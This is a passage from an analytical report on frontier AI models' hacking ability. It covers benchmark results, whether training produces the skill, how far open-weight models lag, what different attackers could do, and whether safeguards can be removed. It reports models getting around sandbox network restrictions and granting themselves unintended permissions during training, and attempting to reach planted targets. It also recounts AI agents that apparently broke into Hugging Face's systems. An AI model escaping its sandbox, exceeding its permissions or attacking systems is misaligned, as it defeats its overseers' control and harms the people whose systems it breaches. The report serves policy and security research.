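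AISI interpreted its results for GPT-5.5 similarly. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress. Digital Watch reports more cautiously that, according to AISI, further increases could follow quickly if this is happening. The "if" is appropriate because AISI tested a finished model, and one can't tell from a test score which part of the training produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar scores within weeks of each other, which could mean that both had improved their models' general abilities or that both had trained them on hacking tasks.

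The similar doubling times for software tasks (4.2 months) and hacking tasks (4.7 months) also fit the by-product explanation, but they would be similar too if developers were putting comparable effort into training both skills.

### Claude Opus 5, a model without deliberate cyber training

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. If so, any improvement in hacking skill between the two must have come from something else.

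Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, the company's strongest hacking model at the time. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
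| ExploitBench: exploits that can run any code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model looks for a flaw in up-to-date open-source software, without hints, and then tries to exploit it. Opus 5 closed about 99 per cent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws. It closed less of the gap in exploiting them, from 31 per cent on OSS-Fuzz to 75 per cent on ExploitBench.

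AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly protected ones. It finished one network, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It didn't finish Cooling Tower, the industrial network, but on average it got further than Mythos 5. AISI builds these networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them probably depends less on writing difficult new exploits. That would explain why Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the networks but not on the exploit tests.

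The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best published evidence that general training alone can produce a great deal of hacking skill. This evidence depends on Anthropic's word, and avoiding cyber tasks doesn't remove all security work from the training. Ordinary programming includes tracking down crashes, and the public text that models learn from includes plenty about hacking. But such incidental practice is part of what people mean when they call hacking skill a by-product of general training.

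Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 5 in writing exploits is harder to explain. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, so if hacking skill were purely a by-product of general ability, the two should write exploits about equally well. Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Its statement about avoiding such tasks covers only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which weakly suggests that it was less strict with Mythos 5. However, Anthropic had denied explicitly training the earlier Mythos Preview for these skills. Mythos 5 could also be a larger model, or have general abilities that the usual tests miss.

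### MiMo-V2.6, a model with cyber training

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, is unusually open about training its models on hacking. Its paper *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) gives the mix of tasks used in RL for two new models, Pro, with about a trillion parameters, and Flash, with 310 billion. Cybersecurity made up 4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 68 per cent for coding, 13 for visual design, 12 for general tool use and 3 for following long contexts.

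The 4 per cent is a share of the number of tasks, not of the computing used in training. The average length of the model's attempts varied up to 90-fold between sources of tasks, so the cyber tasks may have used much more or much less than 4 per cent of the computing.

The table shows some of the results, as percentages. The last two rows are not hacking tests.

| Test | V2.5 Pro (previous model) | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
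|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 16.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |

These results fit the trained-in explanation, but they don't show how much the hacking practice contributed, because Xiaomi doesn't report a run without the cyber tasks. The new models' hacking scores rose enormously, but so did their scores for programming and office work. Xiaomi had also given the new models extra training on agent work before RL, scaled up the RL itself, and afterwards had the models learn from specialised "teacher" models.

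The odds of success (successes per failure) give a rough way to compare these gains. Between V2.5 Pro and V2.6 Pro, the odds rose about 11-fold on DeepSWE, a programming test, and a similar 9-fold on SEC Bench Pro, where models reproduce complex flaws from bug reports. On CyberGym they rose more than 20-fold. Xiaomi's cyber tasks, like CyberGym's, involved triggering known flaws, so the trained-in explanation predicts an extra gain there. But the odds rose about 35-fold on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of command-line work, so the CyberGym gain isn't clearly larger than the model's general improvement.

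Xiaomi corrected faulty tasks in CyberGym before using it, so its score of 94 per cent isn't comparable with other developers' results. On Xiaomi's own cyber test, which is not in the table, V2.5 Pro scored zero and V2.6 Pro scored 80.2. The zero is odd, because V2.5 Pro solved 40 per cent of CyberGym. It may have failed some requirement of the in-house test's format, in which case much of the apparent jump has little to do with hacking.

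Comparing the models with one another is more informative than comparing them with their predecessor. Flash and Pro were trained on the same mix of tasks, and their scores are nearly equal on CyberGym and close on programming. But on two tests of exploitation, Pro scored much higher than Flash: three times as high on ExploitGym and almost twice as high on ExploitBench. So models with the same cyber training and similar programming scores can differ greatly at exploitation, probably because one is larger. This weakens the case that Mythos 5 must have been trained on hacking to beat Opus 5 at it.

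Opus 5 also did better than V2.6 Pro on both exploitation tests, although Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of its training and its programming score is only about two points higher. The closed models' scores on these two tests match those their developers published, so they may come from tests run under different conditions. But if the comparison is roughly right, a model doesn't need practice at triggering flaws to be good at exploiting them, and V2.6 Pro's practice didn't make up for whatever else it lacked.

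Xiaomi ran something closer to a controlled experiment on a small 9-billion-parameter model. It first trained the model on examples from a larger MiMo model, with cyber tasks making up 14 per cent of the text. It then used RL to train separate copies further on coding, cyber, general and visual tasks. The copy trained on cyber tasks improved from 31.3 to 47.0 per cent on a small in-house test of similar tasks.

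This shows that a small model can get much better at the kind of hacking task it practises. But Xiaomi reports each copy's results only in its own field. Testing the coding copy on the cyber tasks would have shown how much of the gain coding practice alone could produce.

### Unplanned practice

A model might also practice hacking without its developer intending it. During training, the model works in a sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what it can do. If getting around a restriction earns the model a higher score, RL makes that behavior more likely.

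The LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* argues that Mythos Preview gained hacking skill by breaking restrictions during its training. Anthropic had reported that the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data to shortcut its task in about 0.01 per cent of training episodes. The author estimates from public data that the model went through roughly 100 million episodes, which would mean about 10,000 such shortcuts and about 100,000 further cases in which the model gave itself more permissions than Anthropic had intended. The author is around 70 per cent confident that this practice made Mythos Preview noticeably better at hacking.

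The numbers are large enough to take seriously, given that CTF-Dojo improved Qwen3 models with 486 examples. But a model that repeats one trick 10,000 times probably learns little from it. Mythos Preview may have known only a few ways out of its sandbox but more ways to gain permissions, though this is a guess because Anthropic's percentages don't show how varied the episodes were.

Commenters on the post also object that the tricks may have been easy compared with ordinary hacking exercises, and that rewarding them may have made the model more likely to hack without making it better at hacking. One commenter thinks there is nothing to explain, because hacking requires approximately the same skills as programming. Another points out that Opus 5 gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 but is much worse at writing exploits. The author replies that this comparison comes from Anthropic's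 monitoring of how its staff use the models, so it doesn't show what each model did in training.

An OpenAI test also shows that a model can be good at hacking without being in the habit of breaking out of its sandbox. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it is far better at hacking. This result is compatible with the idea of unplanned practice, since later training could have removed the habit and left the skill. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model that stays in its sandbox is bad at breaking out of one.

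### The missing experiment

To separate the explanations, a developer would have to train two models identically, except for training one on hacking tasks and giving the other the same amount of extra training on coding tasks. The skill would be a by-product if both models became equally good at hacking, and trained in if the first became much better. The developer would need to test separately for finding flaws, exploiting them and attacking whole networks, because the answer could differ between these skills.

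Comparing released models is a poor substitute for this experiment because the models also differ in size, data and amount of training. Fine-tuning studies avoid that problem by starting from a single model, but they begin after the developer has finished most of the training. Their results also vary, from little or no gain for gpt-oss to a near doubling of Qwen 3.5's CyberGym score. The studies seldom check whether the same amount of extra coding practice would have helped as much.

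Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for V2.6 Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Repeating Flash's RL without the cyber tasks would probably cost about $1 million, which is expensive but not prohibitive. No developer appears to have published such a run.

### What developers can withhold

If hacking skill is a by-product of general training, any company that builds a good enough coding model will also have built a good hacking model, whether or not it wanted one. Leaving out hacking tasks or removing exploits from the training text wouldn't prevent this, so a developer could only slow down general progress or restrict what people can do with the finished model. If the skill instead comes from training specifically on hacking, developers can choose whether to include that training, and outsiders could reasonably ask them what they chose.

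Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that filtering training data does little to limit hacking skill. They say many attacks depend on reasoning about a system rather than remembering an exploit, much of the software that attackers could target never appeared in the training data, and an agent can look up what it needs while it works. They conclude that defenders should build their own hacking agents, under strict controls. Their position paper reports no experiment comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. It is also about what a model reads, whereas Xiaomi and Anthropic were deciding what a model practises, which may matter more.

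Opus 5 is the best available example of the effect of withholding practice. It still produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor, and Anthropic still had to block it from writing exploits for ordinary users. But it stayed behind Mythos 5 in exploitation. Anthropic lets it search source code for flaws, which is useful to defenders and which the company blocks on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. Withholding practice may therefore have somewhat delayed exploitation, the more dangerous skill, though the delay may be short if general training continues to add skill at this rate.

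OpenAI has been less clear about its own choice. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI doesn't explain where the model's hacking skill came from.

The same document says that OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, including some of Astra's. The company used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 28 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion, it restarted the large run it had paused. At the beginning of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

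OpenAI presented these delays as a way to make training safer, not as a way to teach its models less about hacking. A pause like this delays new hacking skill whatever its purpose, but it also delays everything else the model would have learned, so a company is unlikely to continue it for long without a strong reason.

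## Open-weight models and who could train them further

A pause like OpenAI's delays only the models of the company that pauses. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can keep training it whatever its developer decides. The danger fine-tuning adds in practice therefore depends on how capable the best open-weight models are and who has the means to improve them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

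Anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model without telling anyone. The developer of a closed model may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it can inspect a customer's training examples, turn the customer away and delete the resulting model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after release. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, so a criminal may not need to do that fine-tuning.

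Downloading a model is much easier than running or training it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and training the model takes more memory than running it. People can rent such chips, so the obstacle is mostly money.

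Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training of closed models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that researchers did this to an older closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar, and concludes that restricting open weights does not address the more basic problem. But a company that discovers such misuse can ban the customer or close the service, while nobody can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded.

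### AISI's measurement of the gap

The most careful comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, then counted the months between their release dates and those of closed models with similar skill. These open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, while open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months.

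AISI tested the models on 70 of the 96 single tasks in its suite so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each matched the same closed models when AISI used the full suite and 50 million tokens, so the low token limit doesn't explain the result. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities.

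The gap was wider on simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this range was longer than the headline figure suggests. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the single tasks because it has fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they were bad at long tasks.

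The open-weight models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | $46 | $1.19 | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) |
| Average task that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved | $6.12 | – | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) |
| Average task that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved | – | $0.28 | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) |

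An attacker could run DeepSeek's model on the cyber range about seventy times for the price of running Opus once. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek's model occasionally got past the step where it usually stalls.

Safeguards had little effect on the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the models' abilities because it made no special effort to elicit them fully. It also didn't fine-tune the models. Further training nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym, so an attacker who could train GLM-5.2 equally well might have been less than four months behind.

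The same gap in months can also mean a larger or smaller difference in skill, depending on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a closed model that is seven months ahead has a horizon about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)). If they double every 2.9 months, its horizon is more than five times as long. The best closed models could therefore increase their lead in skill even if the gap in months shrank.

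### Open-weight models since July

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 independently and also found its hacking skill close to that of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the possible achievements, compared with 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it averaged 17 steps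 and finished once in ten attempts. It was also the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but Irregular found that it solved nothing on FrontierCyber, the test on real products.

The evidence on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, is more worrying. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures: GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, a researcher spent less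 than an hour in total directing GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of free rivals to its products. But CAISI, which has no products to sell, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed model of April, but not with those of the summer. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5, from June, produced 132 ExploitBench exploits of the same kind.

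The newest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and made open-weight in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the numbers. K3.1 Pro finished a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into Zero Energy, though both of OpenAI's Astra models had. A successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. With so few successes, either model could be considerably better than the other.

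| Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months | Compared on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 | Single tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | Single tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 | Ranges |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 4 | Writing exploits |
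| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 | Ranges |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. If it continues, open-weight models as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, would arrive between about March and June 2027. Martin reports that NCSC also expects today's best closed capabilities to reach open-weight models in 2027. Neither estimate is certain, since the Astra models may have made a jump that takes longer to copy. But GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's jump in writing exploits after only about four months.

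### What different attackers could do

To fine-tune an open-weight model, an attacker needs money for computing, suitable training data and people who understand both hacking and machine learning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify which attackers they have in mind before testing a model. It describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon (here, how long they can work towards a goal). Data isn't a separate attribute, but it matters a great deal for fine-tuning. The table applies these ideas to three kinds of attacker, and the sums of money in it are rough guesses.

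| | Money | Data | Expertise | Most likely approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Up to a few thousand dollars | Public examples | Can run other people's software | Use a published model, perhaps one that someone else has modified |
| Organised group | Tens of thousands to millions | Public examples and records of its own attacks | Skilled hackers, perhaps a few machine-learning engineers | Fine-tune a good open-weight model for the attacks it carries out most |
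| State | Many millions | Secret zero-days and records of many operations | Large teams of both kinds of specialist | Large-scale reinforcement learning, or a model of its own |

A lone criminal can probably afford to remove a model's safeguards, but probably not to make it much more capable. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Wei and colleagues improved a small model for less than $36, but that model started out far less capable than GLM-5.3.

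Money is less of an obstacle for a successful ransomware group, since reinforcement learning for even Xiaomi's larger MiMo model cost only $2.6 million. Expertise is probably harder to get, because engineers who can run such training have well-paid legal work. Still, the team behind Feyospace-v1 had only seven people.

The upgrade from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro gives an idea of what a well-funded organisation could do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, with Moonshot using much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. A state or a rich company could have downloaded K3 and tried something similar. It might well have achieved less, because it would have lacked Moonshot's tasks, software and experience. But it could have concentrated on hacking, whereas Moonshot trained the model in hundreds of fields.

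Attackers can also wait for the next model. GLM-5.2 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Two months after its release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which produced 50. A criminal who had spent those two months fine-tuning GLM-5.2 would probably have done better to wait. Fine-tuning makes more sense for someone who needs a skill that ordinary developers don't train, or who wants a skill before everyone else has it.

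The differences between attackers also matter less if fine-tuned models spread. If one capable group publishes, sells or loses its weights, a lone criminal can use the model without the money or expertise needed to train it.

### How closed models restrict attackers

A closed developer can give different customers different versions of a model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

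OpenAI also reports that Astra's refusals hold up much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's under deliberate pressure, including during long tasks, and that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. These are the company's own tests, and they don't show that Astra's refusals always hold. But even when attackers got past Claude's refusals in the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could notice and act. No developer would have been monitoring the group's use if it had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

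Open-weight models have weaker safeguards even before anyone changes their weights. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never defeated the Claude models' safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests it was given, but none of ten exploit-development tasks. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests.

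CAISI measured the gap with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off, so it compared open-weight models with versions that ordinary customers can't buy. For a criminal without special access, an open-weight model that is four months behind may already be more useful than the best closed one.

Developers of closed models can also change their rules after release. Martin reports that Anthropic said in December it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Neither measure would work on a model people had already downloaded.

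### Marginal and absolute risk

Developers who publish weights often defend the decision by arguing that the marginal risk is low. Zhang defines marginal risk as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already available. Absolute risk is the total risk once the model is released. If criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good, a new release may have a low marginal risk even when the absolute risk is high.

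Comparing a release with the models already available is a reasonable way to judge a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers have an equivalent. But each release changes the baseline for the next, so small increases can compound. Suppose every new model raises the expected yearly harm by 10 per cent compared with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the expected harm is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

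Something like this may have happened in 2026. K3 scored only 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further on The Last Ones. Yet within five months of GLM-5.2's release, people could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

Developers can also argue that a competitor would soon release a similar model. If they are right, releasing first only makes the harm start earlier, so a developer whose competitor is one month behind is responsible for one extra month of harm. But if the competitor reasons the same way, both release sooner than either would have alone.

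A fixed baseline keeps the risk from earlier models in the calculation. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, compares a model with a world without generative AI. But such a threshold can count against a release that would add no risk beyond that of existing models. Developers would do better to report both the risk a release adds and the total risk against the fixed baseline. Both also depend on defences, and if defenders repair flaws quickly enough between releases, the total risk could fall while the models improve.

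### The case for open weights

Open weights let an organisation run a model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. A hospital could search its private code for flaws without revealing those flaws to an outside company. Users can also adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change. AISI acknowledges these benefits, and some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

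Defenders already use open-weight models. Hugging Face used them in fending off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Closed models can be less helpful, since the most cautious model in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused almost a fifth of requests from people defending a network.

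In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues more broadly for wide access, on the grounds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. Saxe adds that skilled teams could already break into any organisation they wanted, and that attackers have for years had AI they could use to deceive people, but it has not transformed their operations.

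The first point is strong for large software companies, but a small clinic that can't install updates promptly gains little from its allies' computing power. A flaw that a model finds is useful to attackers until everyone has installed the fix. And the fact that elite teams already have this skill doesn't show that giving similar skill to many more people would be harmless.

So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also sees the heavy load on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. One would expect a wave of disclosures if defenders were clearing out old flaws, and also if attackers were about to have many more to choose from, so the number of disclosures can't show which matters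 more.

Restrictions could also push users elsewhere. Gomes notes that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips that AI needs, and argues that without open weights, many others would depend on foreign companies or turn to unsupervised sources. This is a better argument against a general ban than against holding back a few models that are unusually good at hacking, because a country can use AI in its schools and hospitals without the best exploit-writing model.

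Developers also have intermediate choices. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes, and published the weights later. The delay gives defenders a head start, though a short one if the weights follow within weeks.

### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

Developers don't yet have a reliable way to publish a model that people can adapt for ordinary work but not for attacks. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them expensive.

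The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, because it is hard to remove knowledge from a trained model. Filtering has considerably reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and one team's filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But results vary, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They regard it as an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much. Removing every example of a software flaw from the training data would also make a model a poor programmer.

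Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowered it before publishing the weights, as Maier describes. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also reports the decision. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, perhaps because attacking those networks depends less on writing new exploits. The value of the reduction depends mostly on how much training it would take to restore the skill. If a few hundred examples are enough, the reduction mainly stops people who don't train models at all, but if it takes as much training as teaching the skill from scratch, the reduction is an important achievement.

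If a defence raised the price of restoring a skill from $1,000 to $100,000, it would stop most lone criminals, but only until someone shared a restored copy. It would not stop a state or a rich ransomware group.

Gomes therefore proposes putting controls in the chips to record large training runs or limit unauthorised ones. This could work whether or not the model resisted tampering. But it would require international agreement and new hardware, and attackers could keep using existing chips. Removing safeguards also takes so little computing that a limit on large training runs would probably not prevent it.

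## From test results to destructive attacks: the argument and its premises

No published test of a language model ends in lasting damage, and the known harm in the three main attacks by agents was theft. Anyone who expects hacking to become much more destructive is therefore relying on an argument that goes beyond the test results. It has five premises:

1. Models' hacking capability will keep rising.
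2. Malicious actors will obtain it, by getting access to closed models or by training open-weight ones.
3. Models that succeed in tests will also succeed against defended systems.
4. Attackers can and will turn intrusions into serious damage.
5. Defenders will not keep pace.

"Much more destructive" can mean that familiar attacks become much more common, or that the worst attacks become much worse. The expected harm in a year is roughly

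number of attempts × share that succeed × average damage per success

If attackers make ten times as many attempts and their success rate halves, total harm rises fivefold, even though no single attack is worse than before. This conclusion requires assuming much less than the full argument does.

| Premise | Many more familiar attacks | Attacks far worse than any so far | Serious damage by an agent that nobody told to attack |
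|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rising capability | Not needed | Probably needed | Probably needed |
| 2. Malicious actors obtain it | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 3. Success on defended systems | Only on weakly defended ones | Needed | Needed |
| 4. Intrusion becomes damage | Criminals already manage this | Needed | Needed, but the damage could be accidental |
| 5. Defenders fall behind | Only the weakest have to | Needed | Needed |

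If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, multiplying them would put the chance of the middle conclusion at 33 per cent (0.8⁵). They aren't independent, so the figure is useful only as a warning that five plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. If capability rises very fast, for example, models are more likely to beat live defenders, which supports premise 3. Better models also help defenders, which counts against premise 5.

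### Rising capability

Models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every few months up to early 2026, and the best models have since exceeded that trend. This matters only if test scores predict what models can do in real attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion gives us a way to check whether they do.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, concludes that nobody could easily have predicted the details, but that an attack of this kind was within the expected reach of leading models with their safeguards off. The agents had used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) across the two companies' systems. According to Epoch AI, several independent tests had already shown the necessary skills. GPT-5.6 Sol had found zero-days in widely used software while attempting FrontierCyber, and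 it and Mythos 5 could both consistently take over AISI's simulated company network. On ExploitBench, Mythos had once written a browser exploit that was more reliable than the best earlier human attempts.

AISI had recently described an incident that hinted at the behaviour. After receiving an impossible challenge by accident, a model tried to get into the testing infrastructure directly and set off a security alert.

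Warnings are easier to find after an attack, when one can pick out the tests that pointed to it and ignore any that pointed to attacks that never happened. Also, most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model with no published scores. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, which the Epoch AI piece's author wrote as abstatisticalconsulting, argues, however, that the attack didn't require a jump beyond the known abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems right for the individual skills but is less clear for the cooperation of hundreds of agents, which none of these tests measured.

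Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, for example because of data or energy shortages, but could also accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and the UK, said in an alert that AI would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

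Nothing published since February rules out a slowdown, but some models released since then take over a hardened simulated network on every completed run. Even if premise 1 were false and progress stopped now, most attackers would still be catching up with the best models, so criminals' capabilities would keep rising for a while.

### Access to the best models

In July, Epoch AI thought the most capable models had probably been mainly good for security so far. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use them for hacking, open-weight models were less capable, and people were disclosing and fixing far more serious vulnerabilities than before. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports the point about access, since the company had never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

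These restrictions delayed wider access by less than hoped. Epoch AI noted that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the earlier trend, so it was hard to know how long open-weight models would take to match them. Open-weight models took about four months to match Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. If the usual gap holds, one may match the Astra models in the first half of 2027. Zhuo and colleagues add that closed models can leak, that other developers can build equivalents, and that some attackers know how to train leading models themselves.

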